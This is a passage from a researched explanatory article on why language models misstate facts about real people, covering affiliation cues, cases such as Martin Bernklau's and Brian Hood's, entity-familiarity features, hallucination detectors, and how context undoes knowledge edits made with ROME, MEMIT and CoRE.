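| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 6.16 |

Voters in the survey answered about themselves, but the models answered about "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party". A party's leaders may hold stronger views than its voters, so some of the apparent exaggeration could be accurate. The human estimates are a fairer comparison because people answered the same question as the models, and all six models exaggerated more than people did. Results also differed widely between questions, especially for Llama 3 8B, which the averages don't show.

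When Jeoung and colleagues explained the bias to the models before questioning them, a related measure of stereotyping fell from 115 to 27 for GPT-4 but rose from 11 to 17 for Llama 3 8B.

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, found that newer models are accurate about how parties compare but not about how much each one emphasises an issue. They tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on eight Japanese and South Korean parties. The reference answers came from a project whose coders calculate the share of each election manifesto that deals with a given issue.

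When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time. Always naming the same party would have scored at most 22.2%. When asked to place a single party in one of four levels of emphasis, the models were right only 22.4% of the time, whereas always choosing the lowest level would have scored 37.9%. Part of this shortfall arose because Claude declined to answer more than half of the placement questions.

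The result is the reverse of what Lehmann and colleagues found for rivers and buildings, where models' separate estimates were more accurate than their comparisons. This is probably because many texts give the length of the Danube, but few state what percentage of a manifesto is about welfare. When Attia and Chudziak put the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6%. The models could therefore use the scale, and most of their errors came from not knowing the values rather than from cues overriding values they had stored.

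A language model can also use a person's affiliation to fill in missing details about them. Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano write 8,000 CVs for their invented researchers, about whom it had only names, fields and universities to go on. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, far more often to those at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure in the United States is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

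A model can reproduce a community's typical reaction to an event with little information about the event. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, adapted models to groups such as Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers, either by describing the group in the prompt or by training on its posts. They then weakened the attention components most closely linked to a particular event, such as the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, and checked that the models could no longer recall it.

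Next they showed the models posts about the event with identifying details removed, and classified the responses by type, such as disputing a report, proposing another cause or demanding evidence. They compared the mix of responses with the real community's on a scale from 0, for identical mixes, to 1. The adapted models scored 0.11 to 0.13, compared with 0.08 for models that kept their knowledge of the event. Models adapted to the opposing community scored 0.30, and unadapted models scored 0.44.

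This is not very surprising for the models that received only a prompt, because the prompt described the perspective to take. The trained models are better evidence that a community's stance can persist without the facts, though Gerard and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge of the events may have survived. They also asked the models to speak as members of a community, not to report what a particular member had said.

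### Facts on record

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to factual reporting about real people, but it does not vary affiliation. The researchers asked 11 models to identify who wrote each of a set of quotations. One of their two datasets has 7,964 quotations, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They matched the quoted authors for fame by the number of Google results for their names.

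Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly named the author only about 25% to 27% of the time on this dataset. All 11 models were more accurate for white authors, particularly white men. Matching writers by fame has limits, since their quotations may still circulate very differently.

The models also left out names they could supply. GPT-5.1 correctly named Alice Walker as the author of a quotation when asked directly, but when asked to summarise the quotation's context, it neither mentioned her nor gave a wrong name in her place. It named a similarly famous writer in both cases. An accuracy test made up only of direct questions would miss the omission of Walker.

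### Martin Bernklau and Brian Hood

The German journalist Martin Bernklau spent decades reporting on court cases in and around Tübingen. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how the chatbot would treat his articles. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Copilot described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on widowed people.

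According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, these descriptions fitted defendants in cases Bernklau had covered. Copilot also gave out his address and phone number. He filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person counted as the author of the statements. After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the claims disappeared for a few days and then returned.

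In *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, published by the broadcaster DW in May, Ibrahim (2026) reported that a retired journalist's attempt at legal action had initially failed, and mentioned no later success. DW's summary does not name the journalist, but the details match Bernklau's case.

Brian Hood helped expose a bribery scandal in the early 2000s that involved a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. ChatGPT named him as one of the guilty parties, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). Sands (2023), in *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?*, adds that ChatGPT wrote that Hood had pleaded guilty and gone to prison. Hood, by then the mayor of a district near Melbourne, said in April 2023 that he might sue OpenAI for defamation. He later dropped the case and told the regional newspaper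 The Courier that the cost was a large factor.

Each chatbot connected a man to the right events but gave him the wrong role in them. Words about crime may have occurred so often near each man's name that they outweighed the less common fact that he was a reporter or a whistleblower. Nieman Lab attributes Bernklau's case to his many bylines on crime stories. But nobody examined the models' internals in either case, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. The news accounts also don't establish that either model could give the man's true role if asked differently.

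Text from the web may also have contributed. The technology site The Decoder reports that Copilot cited several sources for its claims about Bernklau. Most were irrelevant, including videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem, but one was by Bernklau himself. If Copilot had his court reports in its prompt, they acted as contextual cues, and Copilot may have misread them. If it had only his name and location, the association with crime must have come from its weights.

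The accounts of Hood's case mention no web sources. However, Sands describes people asking ChatGPT about Hood's role in the scandal, a question that already associates his name with bribery. Asking who exposed the scandal would have been a useful comparison.

### When affiliation is good evidence

A model that ignored affiliations would make other mistakes, because an employer or profession can distinguish people with similar names. Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, describes a lawsuit over a summary in which Microsoft's Bing search engine merged the biographies of two men named Jeffery and Jeffrey Battle. One of them belonged to a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban.

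Models use context to distinguish entities that share a name. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2, Mistral 7B and three Llama models on names that can refer to several entities, such as "Georgia". They checked whether the vectors for each entity formed a separate cluster. In Llama 2 7B, the separation score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, where 1 would be perfect. Each model's best layer scored between 0.8 and 0.9.

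Enrichment also takes place in these early layers, so an affiliation that appears before a name could affect whose attributes the model loads. A misleading affiliation could make it load the wrong person's. But Sakata and colleagues tested context in general and did not isolate employers or institutions.

Affiliation is also useful when a model knows little about someone. Suppose that 80% of a magazine's contributors support free trade. For an unfamiliar contributor, "supports free trade" is the best guess, and it will be right four times in five. For someone with a public record, the two kinds of evidence combine as follows, if the record and the magazine are independent clues to the person's view:

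*odds given both = odds from the magazine × strength of the record*

The strength of the record is the probability of that record if the person supports free trade, divided by its probability if they oppose it. With no record, this ratio is 1, so the odds of support stay at 4 to 1. If a well-known contributor has argued against free trade for years, the ratio might be 1/1,000. The odds of support are then 4 to 1,000, and the model should be more than 99% confident that the person opposes free trade, despite the magazine affiliation.

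### How to test it directly

None of the experiments above first confirms that a model can state a real person's view and then adds a misleading affiliation. To test this directly, a researcher could ask a model about people who have published in a magazine with a clear political leaning. One group would be people whose recorded view the model states correctly when asked repeatedly, in several wordings, with no mention of the magazine. The other would be real but obscure people whose view it consistently fails to give. In each group, half would hold the view typical of the magazine and half would not.

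| | View typical of the magazine | View untypical of the magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Known person | The right answer should not change | A switch to the typical view suggests displacement |
| Unknown person | A guess from the magazine will be right | A guess from the magazine will be wrong but reasonable |

The prompt would first state, truthfully, that the person has written for the magazine, and then ask what view the person has expressed. It should ask for a recorded view because asking what such a person probably thinks invites the model to infer the answer from the magazine. It should also allow "I don't know" as an answer.

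Two more versions of the prompt would help explain any switches. One would mention a magazine with no particular leaning, to show how often an extra sentence alone changes the answer. The other would say that someone else writes for the political magazine. If this also moved the answer towards the magazine's typical view, the cause would be closer to semantic leakage than to an inference about the person.

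Suppose the test includes 200 known people with atypical views, and 12% of the answers switch after the political magazine and 5% after the neutral one. The 7-point difference would have a margin of error of roughly 5 points if the two sets of answers were independent, so a much smaller sample could easily miss it. In an open model, researchers could also measure how much the right answer's lead shrinks, which would detect an effect even when no answers switch.

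The people would have to be matched for how much information the model stores about them. Writers with untypical views may have left a thinner or more mixed record, and that alone might make the model's answers about them easier to change. Also, a sentence in the prompt can test only the effect of mentioning the magazine there. If a writer's name often appeared next to the magazine's in the training data, the association may already affect the model's answer without that mention. Selecting only people whose views the model describes correctly would then exclude the worst-affected cases, possibly including people like Bernklau.

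## Barack Obama and Chicago: errors that look like recall inside the model

When a chatbot attributes a defendant's crimes to the reporter who covered the trial, the user can't tell from its confident tone that the answer is wrong, though the model's internal vectors might show the error. Several models represent whether an entity's name is familiar, and this signal influences whether they answer at all. But a model can be wrong about a familiar entity. It may store a great deal about Barack Obama and still say that he was born in Chicago, where he built his political career, instead of Honolulu.

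### A signal for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a residual stream vector as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

*vector ≈ a₁ × direction 1 + a₂ × direction 2 + … + a constant vector*

Training penalises every nonzero strength *a*, so only a few directions are active for any one vector. These directions are called *features*, and many correspond to something a person can interpret.

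The researchers asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they scored each feature:

*separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it*

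The best features worked for all four entity types. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

To test whether the features affect answers, the researchers added the features' directions to the model's vectors, a technique called *steering*. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unfamiliar entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but could lead the model to invent facts about a made-up athlete.

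Steering with the unknown-entity direction also affected recall by making later heads, including those that normally extract the entity's attributes, attend less to its name. But the added vectors were about twice as large as the existing ones, so these results show that the features can have these effects without establishing how strongly they act in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama.

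Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features pushes the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information to answer. A name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress that reply. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" does not activate them, so Claude declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

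### Recognising a name is not knowing the fact

These features respond to the entity, not to the particular fact in question. Ferrando and colleagues count a player as known if the model gets two attributes right, even if it gets the player's birthplace wrong. Anthropic found that the mechanism in Claude can fail this way without steering. A name can be familiar enough to suppress the default refusal even though the model knows nothing else about the person, and the model then makes up a plausible answer.

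Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured recognition and accuracy on the same people. He asked four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, to identify each of 126 athletes in one sentence. A third of the athletes were famous, a third real but obscure, and a third invented. He trained a probe to distinguish famous names from invented ones, using vectors from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

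The probe's score is an *AUROC*, the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last two columns count the famous athletes a model described correctly in all five responses.

| Bielik model | Famous or invented? (AUROC) | All five correct, strict grading | All five correct, lenient grading |
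|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict grading also penalised responses that the length limit had cut off, so the lenient column is probably fairer. Under both gradings, the smallest model distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly but rarely described the famous athletes without error. In a typical mistake, it identified the athlete correctly but added an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

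The models also almost never used the signal. Two thirds of the athletes were obscure or invented, yet Brzezinka found only two refusals and one hedged answer among 2,520 responses.

It was much harder to predict which famous athletes a model would get wrong. A probe on the 11B model reached 0.93, but the error group had only nine athletes, and Brzezinka calls the result suggestive. On the 1.5B model's most evenly balanced split, the probe scored 0.58. Ferrando and colleagues had somewhat more success with a different feature, which responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it separated upcoming right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. So these models contain some information about whether an answer will be correct, but it is weaker than their information about whether a name is familiar.

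### When the name itself suggests the error

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* attributes some hallucinations to associations the model has learned. Many texts mention Obama together with Chicago, so a model can wrongly answer "Chicago" when asked where he was born. The paper calls this an *associated hallucination*. If a model answers "Portland" when asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, it may have used almost nothing from her name except that the question is about a person, and the paper calls this kind of error an *unassociated hallucination*.

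Both examples are illustrations. The experiments asked about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. The paper also describes "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct use of the association, but the statement is false. Obama taught law in Chicago and went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. Their measure is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the original distribution P and the new distribution Q:

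*JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)*, where *M = (P + Q) / 2*

*KL(P, M) = sum over answers of P(answer) × log₂ [P(answer) / M(answer)]*

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. With invented probabilities, and all other answers treated as one, the two examples might look like this:

| Answer | Probability normally | Probability with the name blocked | Divergence |
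|---|---|---|---|
| "Chicago" for Obama | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| "Portland" for Johnston | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

The researchers set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They labelled an error associated if its divergence was above the threshold and unassociated otherwise.

| Model | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
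| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend on the threshold, and other thresholds would be reasonable. Because the threshold is an average, some correct answers fall below it, and an error just below it can depend on the name as much as those answers do. A lower threshold would count more errors as associated.

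The threshold also ensures that associated errors depend on the name, as correct answers do. The paper acknowledges this and reports other similarities that were not used in the labelling. In LLaMA, the vectors at the name were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. At layer 25, the final-position vectors for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while those for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster. These measures are useful evidence but not fully independent of the labelling, since more information from the name tends to reach the final position when the answer depends heavily on it.

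An associated error also may not be a case of displacement. The misleading association comes from the entity itself, as in knowledge overshadowing, so there is no added cue to remove. The labels also don't show whether the model could answer correctly if the question were worded differently. A model might store many facts about a politician but not who the politician's father was.

### What detectors miss

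The researchers then tested five ways of detecting errors. Three were probes on the model's internal states, and the other two used the answer's probability and the person's popularity. For each type of error, they trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested on 200 of each. These are the AUROC values for LLaMA:

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
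| Vectors at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the final position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity (Wikipedia page views) | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The 0.49 means that LLaMA's confidence did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Checking whether five responses to the same question agreed worked only a little better, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.84 for unassociated errors. The probes on internal states did better than chance, but 0.69 is too low to rely on when a false answer could damage someone's reputation.

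A perfect detector of unassociated errors would remove all 7,381 of them from LLaMA's answers, but 1,406 of the remaining 4,912 answers (29%) would still be wrong.

The same difficulty affects training a model to refuse. The researchers trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. That was about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that lead to such errors to only 33%.

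Popularity helps explain why the two types differ. In the least popular third of LLaMA's categories, as measured by page views, almost everything was an unassociated error:

| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| High | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Trusting a model more on questions about famous people avoids many unassociated errors but exposes the user to more associated ones. Even for the most popular people, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones. The paper suggests that associated errors could be a substantial share of the mistakes people encounter. This is plausible, since people probably ask about famous entities more often, but the paper did not measure real use.

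### Does another wording recover the fact?

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) classify errors by whether the model can produce the right answer under other conditions. They call a confident error a *semantic illusion* if any equivalent wording, instruction or output setting recovers the right answer, and a *confabulation* if none does. If the model never answers correctly but sometimes expresses uncertainty, they put the question in a third category.

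The first term comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark.

With ten rewordings of each question, 62% of the errors by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When the prompt invited the models to reply "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%. Many apparent confabulations therefore came from questions on which a model would express uncertainty if the prompt allowed it.

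This test comes closer than the attention measure to testing for displacement, because it checks whether the model can give the right answer. But it requires only one success, which a model can achieve by guessing. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts and 79% in thirty. Kim and colleagues report that the median success rate over thirty rewordings was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Many semantic illusions would fail the stricter six-out-of-six test that Simhi and colleagues used, so the 62% should not be read as the share of errors in which a cue displaced a securely stored fact.

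The two classifications also overlap. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago because of his association with the city makes an associated error. That error is also a semantic illusion if another wording produces "Honolulu" and a confabulation if no wording does.

This may explain an apparent conflict between the two papers. Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations and found that, among methods based on uncertainty, those using internal states were best at detecting confabulations. Many confabulations probably concern entities the model knows little about, and internal signals also detect unassociated errors well. But nobody has applied both classifications to the same errors.

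The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Seven methods that rely on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. Rewording a question is an easy way to find unstable answers, but an answer that stays the same can still be false.

### Did the answer come from the prompt or the weights?

Another kind of probe is meant to identify whether an answer came from the model's weights or from the prompt. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) built training examples for such probes from Wikipedia passages, using Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first checked whether a model could name an entity without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the entity from the passage, so a right answer had to come from the weights. Otherwise, they left the entity in, so a right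 answer had to come from the prompt.

Probes trained on the models' vectors identified the source with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some but not most of the probes' success. A linear probe also worked on two other sets of questions without retraining, but its score fell to 0.72 when an unrelated passage happened to contain the right answer.

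An answer's accuracy depends partly on its source. When the model had stored the fact and the passage was irrelevant, relying on the passage raised the error rate by up to about 70%. Relying on its weights when it needed the passage raised the error rate by about 30%.

When a prompt gives London as the capital of Poland, such a probe might show that the answer "London" came from the prompt, but not whether the prompt contained a correction or a falsehood. It would be less useful for Obama's birthplace, because "Honolulu" and "Chicago" would both come from the weights. Boer and colleagues likewise found that many answers were wrong even when the model had used the appropriate source.

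### Checking the claim itself

Apart from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, these experiments used fairly small open models, and stronger models may make fewer associated errors. But a detector that mainly measures whether a model is recalling something about a person will struggle to catch errors where the model recalls the wrong thing. High probability, consistent responses and a strong internal recall signal therefore cannot replace checking a claim against a source about that person.

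The source must also address the particular claim. An article about Obama's career in Chicago contains both his name and the city but does not establish where he was born. Similarly, a court report with Martin Bernklau's name on it is evidence that he wrote about a crime, not that he committed it. The methods Kim and colleagues tested that add external information to the prompt corrected only about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, perhaps because the added text often lacked the fact the model needed.

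## Tim Cook and the iPhone: related words that bring back the old answer

Adding the right fact to a prompt corrects one answer at a time. *Knowledge editing* aims to correct the model itself, usually by altering a few of its weights to change its answer about a chosen fact. Researchers often test it with false facts, which a model is unlikely to have learned already. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Apple" before an edit and "Amazon" after it. When the question "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" came before the same words, the edited model answered "Apple" again.

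An edited model's answer counts as right if it is the one the edit was meant to produce, even if it is false. The return to "Apple" therefore resembles displacement, except that the cue brings back what the model originally learned.

### Writing a fact into one layer

The best-known editing methods assume that MLP layers load an entity's attributes at the last token of its name. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) based this assumption on *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the entity's tokens, which usually made the answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single internal vector from the first run.

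Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues then treated part of an MLP layer as a key-value store. An MLP layer contains two weight matrices, and the second one, W, turns an incoming vector (the key) into an outgoing one (the value):

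*W × key = value*

At the last token of "Tim Cook", the key identifies the person and the value carries his attributes, including his employer. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one such matrix in three steps:

1. It finds the key by running the model on short random texts that end with the entity's name and averaging the vectors that reach W at the last token.
2. It searches for a value that makes the new answer probable when it replaces the layer's output, again with random texts in front of the prompt. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Tim Cook is a" close to the original.
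3. It changes W so that the key produces the new value, with as little disturbance as possible to the outputs for other keys.

If k\* is the key and v\* the new value, the third step is:

*new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)*

The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves by the same difference, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by a fraction:

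*share of the change = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)*

This fraction suggests one way that context could weaken an edit. Suppose that C is the identity matrix and every key has length 1. The fraction is then the cosine of the angle between k and k\*. If another person's key is at right angles to Tim Cook's, the edit applies none of the change to that person, as intended. But words before a name can alter the vectors at the name. If a sentence about the iPhone turns Tim Cook's key until its cosine with k\* is 0.8, the edit applies only 80% of the change.

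The random texts in the first two steps are meant to make the edit hold in different contexts, but they are unrelated to the fact. ROME did very well on tests that also lacked distracting text related to the fact. In GPT-2 XL, it made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100% of edited prompts, after rounding, and for 96.4% of paraphrases.

### Writing thousands of facts

ROME edits a single fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a successor called MEMIT that can insert thousands together. For each layer it edits, MEMIT looks for the matrix that minimises a total of two errors:

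*total = sum over new facts of ‖new W × k − v‖² + λ × average over ordinary keys of ‖new W × k − W × k‖²*

The first term measures how far the new matrix is from giving each edited entity its new value. The second measures how much the matrix's outputs change for the keys it ordinarily receives, so it protects the rest of the model's knowledge. The number λ sets the balance between the two, and a typical value is 15,000. The best change to the matrix has an exact formula:

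*new W − W = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹*

Here K holds the keys of the edited entities, R holds the gaps between their new values and the layer's current outputs, and C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference between the two methods: ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT accepts a compromise. For one edit in one layer, the formula implies that MEMIT delivers this share of the intended change:

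*s / (1 + s)*, where *s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k*

The quantity s is larger when the key is unlike the ones the layer usually receives. If s is 9, the edit delivers 90% of the change, and if s is 1, it delivers half.

MEMIT can make up some of the shortfall because it edits several layers in turn, from layer 3 to layer 8 in GPT-J. The edit to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8, which is meant to close the rest. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the prompts and 89.7% of the paraphrases. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME to the same facts one after another, the model gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the prompts.

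### Finding words like "iPhone"

Park and colleagues built a benchmark called CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset) to find out how often a related word undoes an edit. They started from the facts in CounterFact and looked up each entity, its old answer and its new answer in Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. They counted anything directly linked to one of these three as a related word. After removing unsuitable entries and 137 facts with no related words, they had 21,782 facts.

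Some related words are much rarer than others. "English" appeared 10,664 times in the full collection, while "Magic Johnson", a related word for Michael Jordan, appeared once. Park and colleagues suspected that rare words would be more distracting. To test this, they made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct with MEMIT and placed a sentence containing a rare or common related word before each prompt. Without an added sentence, 90.9% of the edits succeeded.

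| The added word is related to | Success with a rare word | Success with a common word |
|---|---|---|
| The entity | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| The old answer | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| The new answer | 88.0% | 90.0% |

Rarity made a large difference only for words related to the old answer. For the benchmark, Park and colleagues took the ten rarest words for each item and kept the five closest in meaning to the item, as measured by BERT. In a larger test, however, this did little better than choosing related words at random, with success at 69.1% for the chosen words and 71.7% for the random ones.

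GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each related word. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one sentence says that FIBA, the international basketball federation, regulates international competitions. The full sentence hardly matters, since the related word alone had almost the same success rate (73.2%, against 72.7% for the sentence) on the model edited with MEMIT.

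### Results for Llama 3 and Mistral

The main test used each of several methods to make 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. PMET and JEEP are successors to MEMIT. EMMET also edits many facts at once but, like ROME, must match each new value exactly. CoRE is Park and colleagues' own method. "Related word" means a word related to the old answer, and "general ability" is the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading and programming.

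| Method | Llama 3: no prefix | Llama 3: related word | Llama 3: general ability | Mistral: no prefix | Mistral: related word | Mistral: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.3% | 0.9% | 49.9 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 51.4 |
| MEMIT | 90.9% | 72.7% | 47.1 | 86.5% | 71.0% | 45.8 |
| PMET | 79.1% | 57.6% | 48.5 | 81.6% | 56.7% | 50.1 |
| JEEP | 73.5% | 56.0% | 45.9 | 73.7% | 35.1% | 51.0 |
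| EMMET | 94.2% | 90.5% | 7.4 | 83.1% | 74.3% | 15.3 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 73.7% | 63.7% | 16.6 | 55.3% | 36.9% | 43.5 |
| CoRE | 92.4% | 83.1% | 47.6 | 88.3% | 79.8% | 45.3 |

Every editing method succeeded less often after a related word. EMMET's success rate fell the least in Llama 3, but EMMET also ruined the model's general ability. Naming the old answer itself reduced success more than a related word did, with MEMIT's success rate falling to 46.4% in Llama 3 and 50.5% in Mistral.

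When a sentence naming the new answer came first, the unedited Llama 3 already met the test for a successful edit 40.1% of the time, because a word in the prompt becomes more likely as the answer. A high score in that condition is therefore partly due to the prompt and needs to be compared with this baseline.

### What counts as a failed edit

Park and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens included the new answer and never mentioned the old one. Earlier tests often checked only which of the two answers was more probable. MEND, which trains a separate network to predict the weight changes, succeeded on 51.5% of edits by the older measure and 1.8% by the stricter one, with no distracting prefix in either case.

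The strict measure can also fail a response that is consistent with the edit. In one example, the edit was meant to make the model say that people in Colombia understand English. The model said so, then added that the country's official language is Spanish. This counted as a failure because "Spanish" was the old answer.

A second experiment used a limit of 10 tokens instead of 50, and MEMIT's success in Llama 3 after a related word was 86.5% instead of 72.7%. If the edits were otherwise the same, at least 13.8% of the responses gave the new answer within ten tokens and mentioned the old one only later. That is about half of the failures in the main test. The Tim Cook example is in the other half, because the model answered "Apple" immediately.

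The shorter limit also allowed a cleaner comparison between related and unrelated words. Park and colleagues replaced each related word with a random one, or the whole sentence with a random sentence, and tested the prefixes as plain text and as user messages.

| Prefix before the prompt | MEMIT, plain text | MEMIT, user's message | CoRE, plain text | CoRE, user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word related to the old answer | 86.5% | 73.9% | 93.8% | 84.9% |
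| Random word instead | 88.2% | 85.2% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| Random sentence | 92.4% | 87.4% | 95.4% | 92.2% |

In plain text, a related word did barely more harm to MEMIT's edits than a random one, but in a user's message the difference was 11 points. Park and colleagues suggest that chat training makes models attend more to what users write. Whatever the cause, plain-text tests probably understate how easily a related word undoes an edit in a conversation.

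It is also sometimes reasonable for the model to return to the old answer. A question about who is in charge of the iPhone, followed by "Tim Cook", implies that Cook is in charge of it. The edit changed his employer but not who makes the iPhone, so the text gives the model some reason to answer "Apple". A sentence about FIBA gives no comparable reason to say that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

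### CoRE: making an edit less sensitive to its context

CoRE (Context Robust Editing) keeps MEMIT's formula for changing the weights but changes the search for the new value. The first change is to the texts placed before the prompt during that search. MEMIT's texts begin with common words such as "The" and "Because", which have little influence on the fact. CoRE uses 15 sentences that contain the entity, the old answer or the new answer, so the search must find a value that works even when the text mentions Apple.

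A value found in this way could still rely on details of those 15 sentences. Park and colleagues found that MEMIT's edits made the model's internal vectors differ more between contexts than they had before the edit. CoRE therefore adds a penalty for these differences:

*penalty = λ/(LD) × sum over layers and pairs of prefixes of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²*

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors produced with two different prefixes, L is the number of layers included, and D is the number of entries in each vector. λ sets the strength of the penalty and is separate from the λ in MEMIT. If three prefixes produced the one-number vectors 1, 2 and 4, the squared differences would add up to 1 + 9 + 4 = 14. For 2, 2 and 3, they would add up to 2.

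Both changes helped. In Llama 3, the new prefixes raised the success rate after a related word from 72.7% to 80.1%, and the penalty raised it to 83.1%. In Mistral, the prefixes raised it from 71.0% to 74.2%, and the penalty raised it to 79.8%. When the sentence named the old answer itself, CoRE still succeeded only 55.4% of the time in Llama 3 and 63.0% in Mistral.

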